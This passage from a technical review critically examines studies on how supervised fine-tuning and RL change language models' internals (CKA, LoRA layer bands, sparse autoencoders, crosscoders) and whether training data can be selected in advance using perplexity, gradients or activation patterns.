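CKA is 1 if both models arrange the inputs the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated or enlarged. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the output.

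The distance between the two models' average hidden states rose more sharply, from below 1 in most layers to over 12 at the end of the network. But hidden states are much larger in the last layers of both models, and the team didn't divide the distance by the hidden states' size, so the same proportional change would produce a larger distance there.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the top layers overwrite old information, while the middle layers combine it with new information. They replaced blocks of layers in the base model with the same layers from the fine-tuned model. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, 0.3 points is 42 answers, less than one standard error. Swapping layers tests their effect directly,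 but these differences are too small to show where forgetting happens.

### Training only the middle layers

For a stronger test, the team divided each network into five equal bands of layers and added LoRA matrices to only some bands, keeping the number of trained parameters roughly constant. They then tested the models on GSM8K.

| Model | LoRA in all layers (%) | Best choice of bands (%) | Depth of the best bands |
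|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28 | 37.5 | 20–40% |
| OLMo2-13B | 27 | 30 | 20–80% |
| OLMo2-32B | 29 | 32 | 20–60% |

Training only the first or last fifth of the layers with LoRA gave lower scores than training all layers. With LoRA in only the first fifth, the 13B model scored 22% and the 32B model scored 25%. With LoRA in only the last fifth, the 1B model scored 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

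The 7B model's gain of 9.5 points over LoRA in all layers is about five standard errors on the full GSM8K test set. The gains in the two larger models are less than two standard errors, and the team picked the best of several combinations after seeing the scores. The 7B model also beat the 32B model, which is odd. Something other than mathematical ability, such as answer format, may have lowered the scores.

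The experiment only loosely supports the correlation that Harada and colleagues found. The 7B model's best band is the second fifth from the input by Zhao and colleagues' numbering, although they call it "upper-middle", and it doesn't include the 60% point. The 32B model's best bands end at that point, and only the 13B model's extend past it.

A finer test on OLMo2-13B split the layers into ten bands and used ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech. The model scored 47.7% with LoRA at 40–50% depth and 47.5% at 50–60%. The score dropped to 45.0% at 60–70%, the same as in the first tenth of the network, and to 38.2% in the last tenth. The middle again did best, but the layers just above 60% had no special advantage. All these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no test.

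The experiments therefore suggest that a small update works better in the middle layers than in those near either end. They don't show which layers matter when full fine-tuning updates the whole network. The team also appears to have used GSM8K for both training and testing, so the main result concerns learning a task rather than transfer to an unseen one.

The evidence about old abilities is slightly more direct. On text from IFEval, the 13B base model had a perplexity of 14.53. Training all layers raised it to 14.70, and training two middle bands raised it to 14.54. But the larger rise is only about 1%, and perplexity on these prompts doesn't show whether the model can still do other tasks.

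### How far hidden states move

Huan and colleagues proposed that SFT transfers poorly because it moves hidden states further than RL does. They measured the movement in the three models that they had trained on the same mathematics problems. In each layer, they used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states to two coordinates, then computed the average position before and after training. If $\Delta m_{i,1}$ and $\Delta m_{i,2}$ are the changes in layer $i$'s average coordinates and $L$ is the number of layers, the shift amounts to

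$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Delta m_{i,1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Delta m_{i,2}\right)^2}$$

This discards a lot of information. If the average moves by +30 along the first coordinate in one layer and by −30 in another, the two changes cancel out. The shift also leaves out changes outside the two chosen directions and changes that spread the hidden states out without moving their average.

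The table lists the average shift that Huan and colleagues report for each group of benchmarks, alongside the models' average scores on that group.

| Model | Mathematics: shift | Mathematics: score | Other reasoning: shift | Other reasoning: score | Non-reasoning: shift | Non-reasoning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 27.7 | – | 30.2 | – | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 49.8 | 6.7 | 45.3 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
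| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 32.2 | 10.9 | 44.1 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| RL | 8.5 | 53.8 | 3.5 | 51.0 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives RL's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

On the mathematics tests and the other reasoning tests, models whose hidden states shifted less scored higher. With only three models, that order would occur by chance one time in six in each group of tests. The pattern did not hold on the non-reasoning tests, where SFT did the most harm. RL and SFT with thinking shifted the hidden states almost equally far, but RL raised the average score by about 8 points and SFT with thinking lowered it by about 25. SFT without thinking shifted them three times as far and lowered the average by about 17 points.

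A model with a larger shift isn't necessarily more damaged. If later layers can still use the information, a large shift may do no harm. Even a small shift may do a lot of harm if it changes how the model answers.

### How far token probabilities move

The team also compared the models' next-token probabilities using KL divergence. For example, if the base model gives two possible tokens 50% each and fine-tuning changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.37. A change to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02.

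| Model | KL on MATH500 | MATH500 score | KL on IFEval | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 60.4 | 0 | 69.2 |
| SFT, no thinking | 0.372 | 77.2 | 0.283 | 41.4 |
| RL | 0.084 | 87.8 | 0.019 | 70.0 |

On IFEval, the model whose probabilities barely changed kept its score, and the other lost 28 points. But on MATH500, the model with the larger divergence also improved, so divergence doesn't by itself mean that a model got worse. Some relation between divergence and scores is unsurprising, because a score can't change unless the outputs do.

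A second measure shows which words changed. The team checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the text written by each fine-tuned model. The average change in rank was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for SFT without thinking. In one example, where the user asks for an email telling their boss they are quitting, 14 tokens changed rank in the RL model's output and 158 in an SFT model's. Those 158 included many uses of "wait", "alternatively" and "check".

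The SFT model seems to have carried its habits from long mathematics solutions into an email task that didn't need them. That is a more specific explanation of negative transfer than the distance between hidden states. However, a longer answer has more tokens that can change rank, so the totals exaggerate the difference. The comparison also doesn't show that the extra reasoning made the email worse.

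### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. One feature might be active in Python code, for instance, and another in apologies. The autoencoder computes

$$f = \sigma\big(W_e(h-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $f$ lists the strength of each feature, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. $W_e$, $W_d$, $b$ and $c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features.

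Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied autoencoders of this kind to Gemma 3 1B, a Google model that had already been instruction-tuned. Each hidden state has 1,152 numbers, and the largest dictionary has 262,144 features. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four datasets: 2,000 examples each from MultiNLI (inference), GSM8K and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests), and 50 examples of tool calling.

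Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on held-out examples of the same task and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' raw hidden states, and between their lists of features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The table shows the results for an early and a late layer of the 26-layer model.

| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
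|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw hidden states hardly changed direction, while the features changed a great deal, especially in the late layer. This can happen if the autoencoder subtracts a large component that all the hidden states share. Suppose all hidden states lie near (10, 0), and one of them moves from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity between its old and new values is 0.98, because the large first coordinate hasn't changed. If the autoencoder subtracts (10, 0) as its constant $b$, the remainder goes from (0, 1) to (0, −1), so one feature switches off, another switches on, and the similarity between the two lists of features is zero.

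High raw similarity can therefore hide a meaningful change. But comparing features can exaggerate a small change, because a feature that drops from just above its threshold to just below it disappears from the list of active features. As a control, researchers could add random changes of the same size to the original hidden states. If feature similarity fell as far, the drop would be weak evidence of an effect specific to SFT.

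### Which features switched

To find out what the altered features represent, Chopra identified the main directions in which SFT had moved the hidden states and nudged the original hidden states along them. An AI model then sorted the features that most often switched on or off into seven categories. At layer 22, 25% of these features concerned code after training on GSM8K, and 40% did after training on MultiNLI. Chopra concludes that SFT disturbs features unrelated to the training task.

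These percentages are five features out of 20 and four out of 10. The dictionary may also contain many code features, in which case a random selection would include several. Chopra gives no test scores, so we can't tell whether changes in code features are linked to gains or losses in programming.

Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than other training does, because WildJailbreak had 30 switched features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method selects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals mean only that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity scores don't support the claim either, since WildJailbreak's features changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as in every other task.

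All these measurements use an autoencoder trained on the original model to analyze the fine-tuned one. Chopra considers this an advantage because a fixed dictionary can't adapt to the fine-tuned model. It does ensure that any difference comes from the hidden states. But if fine-tuning creates a new direction, the dictionary has no feature for it and may represent it as a mixture of unrelated ones. This could explain some of the apparent disturbance to unrelated features. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much worse the autoencoder reconstructs the fine-tuned model's hidden states than the original's.

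### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids relying on an old dictionary by learning one set of features for both models. It reads their hidden states together and gives each feature two directions, $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{SFT}}$, for reconstructing the two hidden states. The relative length of the directions shows where the feature matters:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{SFT}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{SFT}}\rVert}$$

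A value near 0.5 suggests that the base and SFT models share a feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the base model has it, and a value near 1 suggests that only the SFT model has it. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* used a crosscoder on Qwen models and found features for self-correction and for checking calculations.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with RL on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues used. Most features were shared, but SFT produced many more features specific to the trained model than RL did, and its 50 most specific features had largely appeared early in training. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA from 77.6% to 30.1%, whereas RL left it at 76.1%.

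The learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL, which could explain some of the difference in features. Also, about half the text used to train the crosscoders was long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembled the SFT models' writing more than the RL models'.

The crosscoder's own training can make shared features look new, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The usual loss penalises the length of both directions. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model, and the crosscoder represents these strengths as $u$ and $v$. With a penalty of 1 per unit, it minimises

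$$(1-u)^2 + u + (0.4-v)^2 + v$$

The best values are $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0$. The feature gets a specificity of 1, although the base model has the concept at 40% of the fine-tuned model's strength. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, without increasing the loss.

In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model had one or both of these problems. Minder and colleagues largely avoided them with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and doesn't penalise length. Shi and colleagues used the older loss, so their results may overstate how many features SFT created.

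### Removing features and blocking gradients

Shi and colleagues also intervened on features, but only in the RL and base models. They selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model didn't, then looked for features that were more active in the RL model. On the selected CommonsenseQA questions, removing these features from the 4B RL model made 43.9% of its answers wrong. Strengthening them in the base model corrected 36.0% of its answers.

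The choice of questions may make both effects look larger than they are. The RL model started with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On PIQA, which has two options per question, strengthening the features corrected at most 32.9% of the wrong answers, while guessing would correct about half. The experiment needs a comparison with random features disturbed by the same amount.

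Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, used crosscoders to compare a version of Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics with RL and LoRA against its base model. Features specific to the trained model reappeared in new crosscoders trained with different random seeds. But in a test with 100 pairs, removing these features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of matching size. A test of this size could miss a small effect, and the result may not hold for SFT. Fujisawa and Kondo also trained crosscoders on two separate sets of hidden states from the base model alone, and found 50 to 200 times as many features that appeared specific to one set as in the comparison between models. A feature can therefore look specific to one side even when both sides come from the same model.

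*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025), a workshop paper, reports that SFT on chains of thought repurposes features shared with the base model and suppresses features found only in the base model. To separate the two effects, the researchers blocked the gradients for one group of features at a time during SFT, so that training could not change that group. Blocking the shared features eliminated the gain in reasoning, while blocking the base-only features preserved it. Strengthening selected reasoning features in base models, without further training, also raised performance by 3.46%.

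This experiment gives better evidence than a count of changed features, because it tests which features learning depends on. It supports the view that SFT reuses existing abilities, and it suggests that learning to reason doesn't require suppressing the base-only features. But shared features usually far outnumber the others, so blocking them may prevent most learning of any kind. A fairer comparison would block an equal share of the gradient in each case. To show that the suppression causes negative transfer, researchers would also have to show that blocking it preserves the model's scores on other tasks.

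## Can useful training data be picked in advance?

Useful training data can be picked in advance, but the advantage over random choice is usually small. Choosing examples by their gradients beat random choice by about 3 points on the intended task with 1,000 training examples, and by about 1 point with 10,000. These are averages over four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the results varied widely between tasks. Choosing data by attention-head patterns beat random choice by 1 to 6 points in small experiments on three Llama models. Perplexity correlated with the gains from training on ten whole datasets, but this result doesn't show whether choosing data by perplexity would work.

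The predictors need different things:

| Predictor | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Candidate data and the base model | How unexpected the data is to the model |
| Text similarity, such as the weighted similarity distance of He and colleagues | Candidate data and a few examples of the target task | How close the texts are in subject and wording |
| Hidden-state similarity | Candidate data, target examples and the base model | How closely the model's hidden states for the texts match |
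| Gradient similarity | Candidate data, target examples and often a short training run | Whether training on one text should lower the loss on another |
| Activation patterns | Candidate data, target examples and a fine-tuned model | Whether the same attention heads affect the loss on both |

Only perplexity needs no examples of the target task, so it ranks datasets in the same order whether the goal is better mathematics or better code.

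### Perplexity

Harada and colleagues measured the perplexity of each of their ten training datasets, or how unexpected the text was to each base model. For many models and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains. Average example length was only modestly related to the gains, and similarity to the benchmark was almost unrelated. They conclude that a model learns most from data close to what it has already learned.

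The paper's introduction calls this relation consistent, but its results section describes it as clear only in "many tasks and models". Perplexity also doesn't explain why mathematics data helped most with mathematics and code data with code.

With only ten datasets, the correlation for a single model and benchmark would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Repeating the analysis with more models adds less evidence than it seems to, because each repeat uses the same ten datasets.

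Answer length could also produce the relation, because short answers lack the easy words that lower average perplexity. In the first section's example, the base model has a perplexity of 2.9 on "It is 56", but its perplexity on a bare "56" would be 10 if it still gave "56" a probability of 0.1. The FLAN datasets contain many short answers, and training on them lowered most scores, so they could account for much of the correlation. Recomputing the correlation without them would be a simple check.

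Low perplexity can't be the only goal either, since a model learns nothing from text it already predicts perfectly. The best data presumably has intermediate perplexity, but a correlation across ten datasets doesn't show which level is best.

Perplexity is less useful for predicting which model will benefit most from fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares variants of a 1-billion-parameter model on commonsense reasoning and two kinds of question answering. It finds perplexity insufficient and proposes other measures that cut the error rate by more than half. This result is compatible with that of Harada and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and compared datasets.

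### Gradients

A gradient shows how training on an example would change the model. Let $G_p$ be the gradient of the loss on a candidate training example and $G_q$ the gradient on an example of the target task. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on the candidate, the loss on the target example changes by about

$$L_q(\theta - \eta G_p) - L_q(\theta) \approx -\eta\, G_q \cdot G_p$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the target gradient is (2, 1). A candidate with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the target gradient, so a training step on it with a learning rate of 0.01 should lower the target loss by 0.03. A candidate with gradient (1, −3) has a dot product of −1, so the same step should raise the loss by 0.01.

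Xia and colleagues turned this idea into a selection method, LESS, in 2024. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, describe how it works:

1. Train the model briefly with LoRA on a random sample of the candidates, and save several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient for every target example and the step that the optimiser would take for every candidate.
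3. Compress these very long lists of numbers with a random projection, in this case to 8,192 numbers each.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each target example, and add up the results over the checkpoints.

In symbols, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(q,p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{\eta}_t \cos\big(\nabla L_q(\theta_t),\, \Gamma_p(\theta_t)\big)$$

where $\theta_t$ is checkpoint $t$, $\Gamma_p$ is the optimiser's step for the candidate, and $\bar{\eta}_t$ is the average learning rate before that checkpoint. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients, which would otherwise depend on things like the length of the text.

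The original method scored each candidate by its best match with any target example and kept the top 5%. Nayak and colleagues found that this rule generally did worse than the alternatives, perhaps because it picks data that suits only some of the target examples. With small training sets, it worked better to go through the target examples in turn and pick the nearest remaining candidate for each, much as He and colleagues did in their test-centred ordering.

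### Gradients against random choice

Nayak and colleagues compared gradients, hidden states and text embeddings using the same selection rule. They sorted about 198,000 instructions from the Tulu V2 collection into ten groups by distance from the target examples, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. The number of target examples ranged from 8 for GSM8K to 81 for BBH.

Only the gradient measure reliably predicted the loss on the target examples, but lower loss didn't always bring higher scores. On four of the five tasks, training on the group nearest by text embeddings led to better scores than training on the group nearest by gradients, even though it left a much higher loss.

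Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, extended the comparison with a cheaper gradient method, which uses only the final matrix. For each token, the gradient of that matrix is the model's prediction error multiplied by its last hidden state:

$$g_p = \sum_t \big(\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t) - e_{y_t}\big)\, h_t^{\top}$$

Here $W$ is the final matrix, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Computing this does not require backpropagating through all the model's layers.

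The table shows how many points each method gained over random choice. The figures are averages over Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo3-7B, calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Target task | LESS, 1,000 examples | LESS, 10,000 examples | Final-matrix gradients, 10,000 examples | Hidden states, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | +6.3 | +2.5 | +1.9 | −1.4 |
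| GSM8K | +5.4 | +3.1 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | +2.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| BBH | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| HumanEval | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The clearest gain is on TyDiQA, where LESS beat random choice in every model and at every training size. TyDiQA has about 5,000 test questions, so a 6-point difference is far larger than the noise. HumanEval had only 148 problems, too few to detect the small differences in the last row.

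On GSM8K, much of LESS's average advantage over random selection comes from unstable random baselines. OLMo3-7B scored 61.5% after training on 1,000 random examples, 28.7% after 5,000 and 70.0% after 10,000, with large differences between seeds. More training data is unlikely to have removed and then restored the model's arithmetic ability, so it may often have failed to answer in the expected form. Without OLMo3-7B, the advantage of LESS with 1,000 examples falls from 5.4 to 2.9 points.

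Length may also explain part of the pattern. Nayak and colleagues found that selecting by gradients favoured shorter examples, while selecting by hidden states favoured longer ones. TyDiQA answers are short passages from a text, while GSM8K requires worked solutions. Gradients did better on TyDiQA and hidden states on GSM8K with 10,000 examples, as we would expect if each method were partly choosing a suitable answer length. Comparing the selected examples with random ones of the same length would help test this.

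The two papers don't independently confirm each other, because Zhang and colleagues took the scores for LESS, hidden states and random choice from Nayak and colleagues on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, after rerunning a few as a check.

### When selection stops helping

The advantage shrinks as the training set grows, partly because the pool contains a limited number of close matches. Nayak and colleagues also prove that the greatest possible advantage shrinks with more examples. But the proof assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

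The advantage of gradients also depends on the candidate pool. When the team replaced Tulu V2 with a newer collection, Dolci Instruct, hidden states and text embeddings often matched or beat gradients on GSM8K, HumanEval and BBH, though gradients stayed ahead on TyDiQA. In some cases no selection method helped. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base did better without fine-tuning.

The computation required is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues estimate that computing LESS gradients for the Tulu V2 pool takes about 56 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3 hours for the final-matrix method. Their figures imply that this step of LESS takes about 1.6 times as much computation as training on the entire pool for two passes. The stored gradients can be reused for several target tasks, but for a single task, selection would have to give better results than training on everything to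 be worthwhile.

Researchers can select training data for a model using gradients from much smaller ones. Nayak and colleagues used gradients from two models of 135 million parameters to choose data for Llama 2 7B, and the results matched or beat random choice on all five tasks. A third small model, Pythia-160M, often did no better than random choice. The success of the other two suggests that gradient similarity reflects something about the data that many models share, more than the internal details of Llama 2.

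Choosing data for one task can also harm performance on others. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that LESS may select examples, such as medical misconceptions, that conflict with a model's general abilities. The score LESS uses doesn't account for these conflicts. Researchers can't detect this negative transfer from results on the target task, so they would also have to test the trained model on other tasks.

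### Mixing simple tasks to prepare for a harder one

Zhao and colleagues, who introduced activation patterns, ran two experiments to test whether the patterns are useful in practice. The first used MathBench, a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese. The Llama models had little training in Chinese, so the task required both mathematics and a less familiar language. The researchers used 100 of the 358 problems for training and the other 258 for testing.

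The team applied the regression described earlier to MathBench and kept the two simpler tasks with the largest weights, GSM8K and RefGPT, a collection of factual dialogues in Chinese. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight of task $i$ and $N$ is the planned number of examples, that task supplies

$$n_i = N \times \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

examples. With weights of 0.6 for GSM8K and 0.2 for RefGPT, and 1,000 examples in total, the mix would contain 750 examples from GSM8K and 250 from RefGPT. The model trained on the mix first and on the 100 MathBench problems afterwards.

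| Model | No training | 100 MathBench problems only | Random mix first | Weighted mix first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 28.68 | 31.78 | 33.82 | 36.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.07 | 36.43 | 34.51 | 40.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.39 | 52.33 | 51.16 | 55.03 |

The weighted mix led to 13, 11 and 7 more correct answers out of 258 than direct training on MathBench, or gains of about 5, 4 and 3 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4, so none of the gains is convincing alone. It is encouraging that all three are positive, but they don't amount to three separate tests because the models answered the same 258 problems.

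The comparison with the random mix is more relevant to prediction, because the weighted and random mixes used the same two datasets. The weighted mix scored 3.0, 6.2 and 3.9 points higher. The random scores are averages of five runs with random proportions, and some of those proportions may have been poor, so an equal mix would be a stronger baseline. Someone who knew only that the test was mathematics in Chinese might also have picked these two datasets without looking inside the network.

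Another problem with turning regression weights into numbers of examples is that the weights depend on how large each task's changes are. If training on RefGPT changed every head half as much, its weight would double from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula would then give 600 examples from GSM8K and 400 from RefGPT, although the same heads would be involved. Dividing each pattern of changes by its overall size before the regression would avoid this.

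The final scores also come from models trained on MathBench problems, so the experiment tests whether practice on simpler tasks prepares a model to learn a harder one, not whether skills transfer to an unseen task.

### Replacing data that isn't available

Zhao and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to testing unseen tasks. It simulates the situation of a developer who wants a model to do well in a field but has only a few examples from it. The target fields were mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, and the candidate training examples were MMLU questions from other subjects.

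For each field, the team fine-tuned the model on the small development and validation sets and computed an activation pattern. They compared this pattern with the one for each candidate question and used the questions with the highest correlations for further training. The table gives average accuracy over the four fields, in percent.

| Model | No training | 100 similar | 100 random | 300 similar | 300 random | 500 similar | 500 random |
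|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 30.0 | 31.7 | 30.3 | 36.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 40.5 | 37.6 | 40.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 57.5 | 56.2 |

Training on the similar questions gave higher scores in all nine comparisons, by 1.2 to 4.4 points. The target subjects contain about 2,300 test questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The largest gains in Llama-7B are therefore fairly strong evidence, but the gains in Llama 3 8B could be noise.

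This experiment controls for answer format better than most, because every question is multiple choice with four options. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 100 random questions raised its score by 2 points, and fine-tuning it on 100 similar ones raised it by 4, so about half of the 4-point gain may have come from practice with the format.

It is unclear whether the attention heads added any information beyond the text. MMLU has subjects close to the targets, such as astronomy and medicine, and a search for similar wording might find the same questions. The paper also describes the random questions once as "unrelated" and once only as outside the target fields. If the team excluded related questions from the random sets, the baseline was too weak.

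### Rewriting the data to suit the model

If a model assigns too low a probability to the text in a dataset, researchers can change the text instead of looking for other data. In *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a copy of the model to rewrite the dataset's solutions. They kept the rewritten solutions that had correct answers and fine-tuned the original model on them. The method, DART, makes the training text closer to on-policy data, which is text the model generates itself, without using a stronger teacher model.

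The reward for each rewritten solution multiplies three numbers: a score for the right answer in the right format, a penalty for shortcuts, and a measure of how natural the text is to the base model. The last of these uses only tokens whose probability $p_t$ is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$S = \sum_{t:\,p_t<\tau} \log p_t, \qquad P_{\text{align}} = e^{\beta \min(0,\; S - T)}$$

The penalty starts when $S$ falls below $T$, and $\beta$ sets how fast it grows. Suppose a solution contains 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, so $S$ is about −46. With $T = -36$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $P_{\text{align}}$ is about 0.6, and a correct solution loses about 40% of its reward. This is close to using perplexity as a training target, but $S$ is a sum rather than an average, so shorter solutions also tend to get more reward.

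The team trained two small models on the harder problems in MATH and tested them on arithmetic word problems, three kinds of logic puzzle and two programming benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| Original solutions | 46.1 | 37.4 |
| The model's own correct solutions | 56.5 | 41.4 |
| RL on the same problems | 56.0 | 42.4 |
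| Rewritten solutions | 58.4 | 44.9 |

Training on the original solutions caused negative transfer, which the rewritten solutions avoided. It is less certain that the rewritten solutions improved on the starting model. More than half of Qwen3-0.6B's improvement came from Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, where its score rose from 50.5% to 59.2%. The answers are yes or no, so the starting score is about what guessing would give. After training on the original solutions, the model scored 20.2%, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. On the two programming tests, the rewritten solutions raised the score by less than a point.

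Removing $P_{\text{align}}$, which explicitly penalises unexpected tokens, from the reward lowered Qwen3-0.6B's average only from 58.4% to 56.9%. That was still almost 11 points above its average after training on the original solutions, so most of the benefit came from having the model rewrite the solutions and keeping the correct ones.

The rewriting model also helped with ARC Challenge solutions, which it hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on the rewritten solutions raised its HumanEval score from 37.7% to 41.6%, while fine-tuning on the original solutions lowered it to 34.0%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the rise is about one standard error. Both models are smaller than those in most transfer research, and small models may have more trouble than larger ones with unfamiliar solutions.

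### Internal measurements against perplexity

None of these studies compared perplexity with internal measurements such as gradients or activation patterns, so they don't show that an internal measurement predicts transfer better. Harada and colleagues compared perplexity with text length and similarity. Nayak and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues compared internal measurements with random choice.

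Their results can't be combined into a ranking either. Researchers tested perplexity on whole datasets of different kinds, but used gradients to pick individual examples from one pool for one target. A measure that distinguishes FLAN from Magicoder well could still be useless for choosing between two mathematics problems.

A direct test would use perplexity, gradients, activation patterns, subject labels and random choice to select separate training sets of the same size from the same pool. The pool would exclude the target task and its close relatives, and the sets would have similar answer lengths. Researchers would then train several models on each set, with several seeds, and measure accuracy on the target task and on others. Comparing the gradient of the final weight matrix with perplexity would be especially informative, because the gradient combines the model's prediction errors, which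 perplexity summarises in one number, with the hidden states that produced them. If selecting by this gradient worked no better than selecting by perplexity, the hidden states would have added nothing useful for predicting which examples help.
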